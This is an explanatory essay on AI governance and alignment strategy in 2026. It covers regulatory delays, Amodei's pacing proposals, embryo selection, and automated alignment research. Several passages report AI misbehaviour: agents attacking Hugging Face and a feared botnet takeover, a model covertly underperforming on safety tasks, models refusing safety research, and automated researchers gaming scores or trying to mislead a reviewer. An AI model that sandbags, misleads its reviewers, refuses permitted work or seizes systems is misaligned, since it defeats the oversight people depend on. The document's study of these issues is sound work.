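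The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and the draft had no specific rules for models of that kind. Legislators added them during the negotiations, but the Commission could not fine developers under them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the final law's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose.

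American states have acted faster, partly because their laws require less. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, while New York will require such reports within 72 hours. Neither law depends on what a particular model can do, so a ninefold increase in AI's time horizon doesn't make either obsolete. But the laws may still be too weak. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

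California's twelve months also exclude an earlier, broader bill, which was introduced in February 2024 and which the governor vetoed that September. Counting from that bill's introduction, the time is 23 months.

International agreement takes the longest. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion during which armies went ahead with such weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two more years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If rules for superintelligence took as long, they would be ready in the early 2040s, after most of the dates in current forecasts.

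### When governments act quickly

Governments can move fast when they already have the authority. In the same week as the outages, the security company Calif announced it had used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies rely on. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and US authorities told organisations to install it, all within days.

The US government took more drastic action earlier in 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *AI #175*, Mowshowitz describes this as a precedent for ordering a model offline with 90 minutes' notice. The model returned after a few weeks. Mowshowitz thinks officials had acted on a misunderstanding, and he calls the system "fully ad hoc". If he is right, the government lacked the knowledge it needed, even though it had the power that Collingridge thought governments would lack when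 they tried to control a technology late.

Both responses needed only a few decision-makers and no new law. Everyone also agreed on what the Java problem was and how to fix it, which is not true of most AI policy. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that broader protection is slow in the United States because it requires Congress, many agencies and local organisations to cooperate, and decades of added procedures have given too many of them a veto. In their view, this makes sudden presidential orders look attractive even where patient work would achieve more.

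Governments have kept up best with familiar, visible problems that someone already had the authority to address. A loss of control over AI would be unfamiliar and possibly hard to see until late, and no institution yet has clear responsibility for preventing it.

### What the public thinks

In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

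Most American voters wanted to slow AI down before the events of 2026. In July 2023, 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach, commissioned that poll and worded the question differently, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't show that people have become less worried. In the Fox News survey of December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

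Polls give some evidence of how much political pressure there is for a faster response to AI. They can't establish whether AI is outrunning institutions, because few respondents follow either closely. That concern is widespread but has not been most people's priority, since hardly any Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem at the end of 2025. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News survey, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

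## Acting before the date is known

Many forecasters give superhuman AI a substantial chance of arriving within a few years, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. These forecasts are a stronger reason to prepare than the mere possibility that AI could soon surpass people, which is hard to refute but justifies very little, because a great many things could happen. How much people should prepare depends on how long protections take to build and what is lost by building them too soon.

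### The case for starting early

Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangerous AI has a constant 15% chance of arriving each year, and that protections against it take four years to build. If people start now, the AI arrives first with probability

1 − 0.85^4 ≈ 48%

If they wait two years for better evidence, the probability rises to 1 − 0.85^6, or 62%. The table shows the same calculation for other yearly chances.

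| Yearly chance of arrival | Protections too late if work starts now | Too late if work starts in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 15% | 48% | 62% |
| 30% | 76% | 88% |

Waiting does the most harm when the yearly chance is about 18%. It matters less when the chance is very low, because protections will probably be ready anyway, or very high, because they will probably be late anyway. Waiting still makes the outcome worse in every row of the table, so not knowing the date doesn't justify it unless starting early has serious drawbacks.

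The example leaves out what people would learn in those two years. But they could learn the same things while they worked, and stop if the evidence became reassuring.

Real protections can easily take years to put in place. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that nearly three years passed between ChatGPT's release and California's fairly light transparency law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had meanwhile estimated that "powerful AI" was one or two years away and wanted transparency rules first and binding ones later.

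Slowing AI down would help more than starting early. If AI developed at half its present speed, four years would bring only two years' progress, and the chance of being too late would fall from 48% to 28% (1 − 0.85²). This assumes that work on protections does not slow down too.

### What early action costs

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI development is that its benefits arrive later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, each year of delay means a million more deaths.

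In theory, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 8,000 would make up for that, because about eight billion people are alive. But nobody can tell whether a particular law lowers the risk by one in 8,000 or raises it by as much. Such a calculation can't justify a measure without a good account of how the measure would help.

Early protections may also not suit the AI that eventually arrives. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models could not yet act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the 15% example, protections are ready in time with probability 52% if work starts now and 38% if it starts in two years. Starting now is therefore better only if the resulting protections are at least 72% as likely to suit the AI that arrives as protections started in two years. Outside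 inspections and better computer security probably meet this condition, but detailed rules for one kind of model may not.

Regulation can also shift power to officials or to companies that are already ahead. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* mentions critics who think Amodei's proposals would secure Anthropic's position and hold back smaller competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei replied to similar complaints in August by saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. He would exempt smaller companies from his proposed law, which meets part of the objection. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, and a slowdown that preserves everyone's position is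 more attractive to the companies in front.

False alarms damage credibility too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that some people called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. Even a well-judged warning can look like a false alarm. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to *Mother Jones*. If that chance is 10%, there is a 90% chance that the disaster will not happen, in which case many people will conclude he was wrong.

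### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Support for a slowdown had been growing inside AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The subject reached a much wider public on 8 September, when the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining work, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή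 Νοημοσύνη*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, adds that he considered Anthropic's safety work sincere. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon also wrote that executives express more fear in private than in public. Coxon's account is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right, since he presented no new measurements of AI.

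Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed three steps:

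1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI expressed support. But Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little about the two dangers Amodei described, because both arise inside the companies before a model is released.

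### Why companies do not simply slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that keeps racing gains a lead if its rivals slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. Each company therefore races, even if all of them would prefer a general slowdown.

A binding agreement would solve this problem, but it might be illegal. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI was an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on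 AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that follow the same law don't need an agreement with one another.

President Trump opposed a slowdown. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and suggested that the campaign to slow it might be political or come from China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*. Huang agreed with him but also praised Coxon's courage. He thinks the panic has created a false choice between safety and fast innovation.

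Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Huang also considers doomsday scenarios scientifically unfounded and thinks companies can pause by themselves if they lose control of their work. The second view has some support, since OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack. But it paused after the damage, and an irreversible loss of control would leave no chance to do that. Huang also has a direct financial interest, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Its shares fell 3.4% that day as investors worried that AI spending might slow.

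China's response was hostile too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Each government thus suspects that a slowdown would serve the other. Even so, they have made a start on cooperation, with the White House taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

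On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Huang, signed a voluntary accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. None of the layers restricts how fast a company may improve its models. At the signing, Trump again described AI as a race with one winner, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

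### Speed limit, pause or ban

On 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his proposed speed limit, a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be.

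Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

A waiting period would have its largest effect during an intelligence explosion. With a 90-day wait, at most four generations of models a year could each help build the next, however capable they were. A 14-day wait would allow 26. Toby Ord has pointed out that the time between generations limits how fast AI can improve itself, which suggests that this interval is a sensible thing to regulate. But developers could keep working with the older model during the wait, and might try to present one large advance as several small ones.

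Many critics want something stronger. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The AI Futures Project favours a pause followed by an international agreement. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that regulators can't safely approve models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do, so companies could carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, particularly as models become harder to monitor. It is a weaker objection to a waiting period, which doesn't depend on testing the model's safety.

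Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. Society could use the time to adapt to the AI it already has.

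Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because AI's benefits are so large. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined. If so, their disagreement is mostly about diplomacy and verification; otherwise, it is about how much risk the benefits of AI are worth.

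Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, mostly agrees with Amodei's essay but doubts Anthropic will act on it. The only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden certain state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic can show that it means this by supporting a bill that would constrain the company.

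### Whose expertise counts

A writer for Prospect objects that journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities simply because they build AI. The writer argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. The linguist Emily Bender complains that the media ignore critics or present them as mere sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulations built around a "future fantasy" distract from the power technology companies already have.

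Prospect's objection is partly right. People who build models know a lot about what the models can do, but have no special knowledge of how governments, armies or markets would respond. Hubinger's estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade depends on both the models' abilities and those responses. Linguists and policy scholars can't see how fast unreleased models are improving. People can also distrust the industry without dismissing the danger. Fithian, for example, wants the public to stop taking its cues from AI companies and also wants an immediate halt. Outside audits and incident reports would help with Stilgoe's concern as well, because they limit what companies can do now.

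Some experts outside the companies still have ties to them. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed researchers as a small world. Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, for example, are married to each other. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. While METR was working on its report on Anthropic, the company offered a job to one person who co-wrote it, and that person declined. METR has since tightened its rules and would now require someone in that position to withdraw. These connections don't make METR's findings wrong, but agreement among close colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

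Even within this circle, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Cotra says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mother Jones adds that if the people with the shortest timelines are right, there is little time to wait for that evidence.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that people alarmed about AI could be right about its direction, towards automated research, superhuman ability and social upheaval, even if they are wrong about its speed and scale. He doubts their view of speed and scale, but thinks the best sceptical arguments don't refute their view of the direction. He also knows of no decisive argument against rapid, large-scale change, so he thinks sceptics should allow for it when societies make decisions.

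Williams points out that people alarmed about AI have often predicted its abilities better than their critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. This record is a good reason to listen when alarmed people predict what AI will be able to do, but it gives less support to their predictions of catastrophe, which have not yet been tested.

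If those alarmed about AI are right about its direction but not its speed, society will still eventually need auditors, secure computers and legal powers to stop a dangerous model, so preparing these now is at worst premature. An immediate pause is much harder to justify without some confidence that they are also right about speed, because its drawbacks would begin immediately. The employees who signed the July statement asked only for the means to slow AI if it became necessary, so even someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 could reasonably have signed it.

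## Calls for smarter people to find the answers

Auditors and legal powers are of little use unless somebody knows how to make a dangerous model safe, and nobody yet knows how to do that for AI that is smarter than people. Many who follow the debate conclude that the problem is beyond them and that smarter people must solve it. That could mean recruiting more of today's best scientists, making future people more intelligent, or having AI do the research.

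### Recruiting able people

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures probably miss dozens of organisations, but the field would still be tiny even if the true number were double. By comparison, Britain alone had about 690,000 green jobs in 2023. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed in 2023 that 100,000 people worldwide were working to make AI more capable, though most of them did not work on frontier models.

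Technical safety research therefore grew by about 26% a year. AI research as a whole grew by perhaps 30% to 40%, so safety's share of it was shrinking.

OpenAI has since increased its safety work. It says the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major research area. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from existing staff who changed projects, and it sped up after the Hugging Face attack. Safety may still take up a small share of researchers' time. If it took 5% in January and all other work stayed level, it would have taken about 8.5% in September. The 77% figure also leaves out AI agents, which now do several times as much work as people at the company.

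Funders are trying to attract talent too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, gave $160 million to Resolution, a new AI safety nonprofit, as Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 1* noted. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year, including computing, the grant would support 80 researchers for five years. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute set up the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million and free computing power to draw in researchers from fields such as mathematics and economics.

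AI safety research does not seem to lack willing people. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes selection for the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. About 600 applicants to the empirical track reached the third stage, but a whole cohort has only about 120 places across all tracks, and about 100 mentors. Many of the 600 may not have been good enough, but MATS had to turn away at least four in five whatever their ability.

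Access to models is scarcer. Researchers outside the companies usually can't study unreleased models, and few can afford large experiments.

The field also lacks agreed methods. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, then estimated how often two of them would prefer the same one. The estimate was 53% before any discussion, close to the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after the researchers had talked in pairs, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence. Some researchers had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work.

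A great mathematician who takes up alignment first has to decide what the problem is, which existing experts can't agree on, whereas one who took up the Riemann hypothesis knew exactly what to prove. This is a reason to recruit exceptional people, since somebody has to invent the missing methods, but it also makes a reputation in another field a poor guide to who will succeed. Newcomers also need time to learn, and anyone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish after many of the dates currently forecast for smarter-than-human AI. Some will end up making AI more capable, as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did, although they were worried about its dangers.

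### Making people more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that today's people can solve alignment within a few years, no matter how many work on it. He wants to halt the development of superintelligence and use the time to make humans smarter. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to his book with Soares, presents this as the most promising of several options, though it says the plan may well fail. AI built only for biotechnology might speed up the work. Enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to pose an alignment problem like AI's.

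*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) uses Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test" to argue for enhancing human intelligence. Under this test, someone who opposes raising a quantity should say whether lowering it would be better and, if not, why the present level is best. The essay argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of catastrophe and that the present level is unlikely to be ideal, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

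The first step is doubtful in the case of AI. If people weren't smart enough to build neural networks, they would be in no danger from them. Smarter people would also be better at building AI, so enhancing intelligence helps only if it improves safety research more than it speeds up other AI work.

The method closest to practical use is embryo selection. A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software then adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a score, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest one. The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

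gain = i × s

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* embryos typically lies above the average. The value of *i* is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before. A better score helps more because it raises *s*.

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of about 11.5 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos and 18.8 from choosing among a hundred. Both figures imply an *s* of 7.5 points, which would require a far more accurate genetic score than anyone had. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues used existing scores, which explained roughly 5% of the variation in intelligence, and estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points. Because siblings differ less than strangers do, *s* for those scores was about 15 × √0.05 / √2, or 2.4 points.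 Individual results vary widely around the average. In the large families Karavani and colleagues examined, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

A later figure comes from Heliospect Genomics, which has a commercial interest in it. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the company was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The table shows how each gain would change the number of exceptionally able children if the parents were average and the spread of IQs stayed the same.

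| Estimate | Average gain in IQ points | Children above IQ 145, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 13 |
| Karavani and colleagues (2019) | 2.5 | 23 |
| Heliospect's claim (2024) | 6 | 47 |
| Shulman and Bostrom (2014), ten embryos | 11.5 | 128 |

If Heliospect is right, 10,000 families would have to take part to produce 34 more children at this level, and few of those children would choose to work on alignment. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations of embryos in a laboratory, and thought five rounds might add as many as 65 IQ points. Scientists would first have to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, as they have done with mice.

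Timing is a more serious obstacle than the size of the gain. A child conceived in 2027 turns 20 in about 2048 and would need several more years to become a researcher. Even a long slowdown might end too soon. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China strike a verified deal and spend a cautious decade solving alignment, but superintelligence still arrives in 2040, when the child is 12. Embryo selection could help with AI only if superintelligence is more than twenty years away, either because progress stalls or because governments hold it back.

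Yudkowsky, too, doubts that genetically engineered children will have time to grow up, so enhancing adults would be much more useful, but it is also much harder. Changes to an embryo's DNA are copied into every later cell, whereas a treatment for adults would have to alter many variants in billions of brain cells, and some of those variants matter mainly while the brain is growing. The most hopeful estimates for achieving a large genetic gain in adults are about five years with generous funding, while sceptics expect at least 15 to 20. Brain implants have mostly restored lost abilities, such as letting paralysed people control a computer. Each extra year of schooling raises IQ by roughly one to five points, but most future alignment researchers already get plenty of education.

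Embryo selection would be controversial even if time were no obstacle. Twentieth-century governments sterilised people they considered unintelligent, and critics fear that ranking embryos by predicted IQ revives the same thinking. The child can't consent, and rich families would have easier access. The scores also predict less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from Europeans. A variant that raises test scores may also raise the risk of some disorder. Defenders reply that parents would choose without state coercion, and that they already screen embryos for serious diseases. Britain forbids selection for intelligence, while American clinics are allowed to offer it. The danger from AI adds little to this dispute, because the children would probably grow up too late to help.

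### Letting AI do the research

People take about twenty years to grow up, and AI systems that do research don't have that delay. AI companies already plan to use such systems for alignment, and OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research.

The best test so far comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten faults that benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents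 shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

Each score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method could not succeed by improving only some of them. A method that achieves 50% on two benchmarks and 2% on a third has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

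The agents reduced all ten faults. In every case the top method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

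The comparison was not quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from dozens of failures. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a company that wants to fix a measurable fault has good reason to use them.

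In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a somewhat weaker AI did much of the work of correcting a stronger one, at least for faults that people had already identified.

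The agents had an easier task than alignment researchers will have with superintelligence. They could try many methods because each took half an hour to train. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, 48 hours would allow only one attempt. Chen and colleagues worry that this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects AI to help with alignment, but probably not fast enough to match a full acceleration in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

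### Choosing what to work on

Someone also has to decide which problems deserve the effort, and AI seems much weaker at this. In the TASTE benchmark, a model sees 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, matched their choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would match it 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic work.

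With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Almost all the models tested fell within that range, and even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions.

The human figure makes the experts look somewhat better than they are, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which the original judges had strong opinions and gave clearly different scores. The experts agreed much less over the full range of proposals. The test also measures agreement with the field rather than correctness, so a model with better judgement than the whole field would score badly whenever the two disagreed.

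*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing AI's proposals with what scientists later did. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The proposals often matched the tasks and methods of 2026 papers, but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

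These results, together with Chen and colleagues' experiment, suggest that AI can already help a good deal with alignment research, as long as people choose the problems.

### Whether people can trust the helper

Using AI to solve alignment looks circular. People need the help because they can't make a very capable AI trustworthy, but they have to trust the AI that helps them. An AI with bad goals could sabotage the research and pass those goals on to its successors.

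Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for such sabotage in four earlier frontier models and confirmed no cases, though two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a newer and more worrying finding from OpenAI, that Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements when a programming task was framed as safety research and 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI had no evidence that the lower rate was strategic.

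*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, considers how an honest AI helper could also mislead people, by making mistakes that nobody notices. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. If AI makes the same kind of error throughout, its work could look convincing to humans and other AIs, leading people to release a dangerous system they believed was safe. Failing to find a solution would be better, since people would at least know that they had failed.

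Such errors could build up, because the plan is for each generation of AI to help align the next. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten in a row succeeding would be only about 60%.

The usual reply is that people needn't trust a helper whose work they can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving AI, even untrusted AI, the tasks with a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as making a model harder to trick. Human researchers would decide what to measure and have more time for work that nobody can reduce to a number. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how well this can work, since mathematicians could rely on Lean to check the proof without trusting Claude.

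However, alignment has no equivalent of Lean. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The monitors caught these attempts partly because the agents made little effort to hide them. According to frmsaul, it is also hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is what people most need to know before they build a superintelligence.

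The reply therefore works for a large and useful part of the research but does not remove the circularity from the rest. Supporters of human enhancement can reasonably assume that smarter people would care about other people, but nobody can produce such people in time. Artificial researchers are available now, but they are supposed to answer the question of whether they themselves have the right aims.

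### Questions that cleverness cannot settle

Some of the questions people want smarter minds to answer are political rather than technical. Whether an AI does what it should depends on whom you ask, and people disagree about whose wishes should count. *Intelligence Augmentation*, an essay on the limits of automation, says of work in hospitals, courts and public agencies that "Trade-offs are political before they are computational." The same is true of the choice between speed and safety. A 70-year-old with an incurable disease might accept a 5% risk of catastrophe for a faster cure, and a healthy 20-year-old might refuse, even if they agreed on the facts.

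Expertise still matters. The podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues disagreed about existential risk mostly because they differed on causes and forecasts, and better research could narrow those differences. The two patients would also choose differently if someone could show that the risk was 0.01% or 50%.

But those guests mostly argued about what AI will do, not about who should be allowed to take the risk for everyone else. OpenAI writes that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". American voters, however, are divided about who should make such choices for them.
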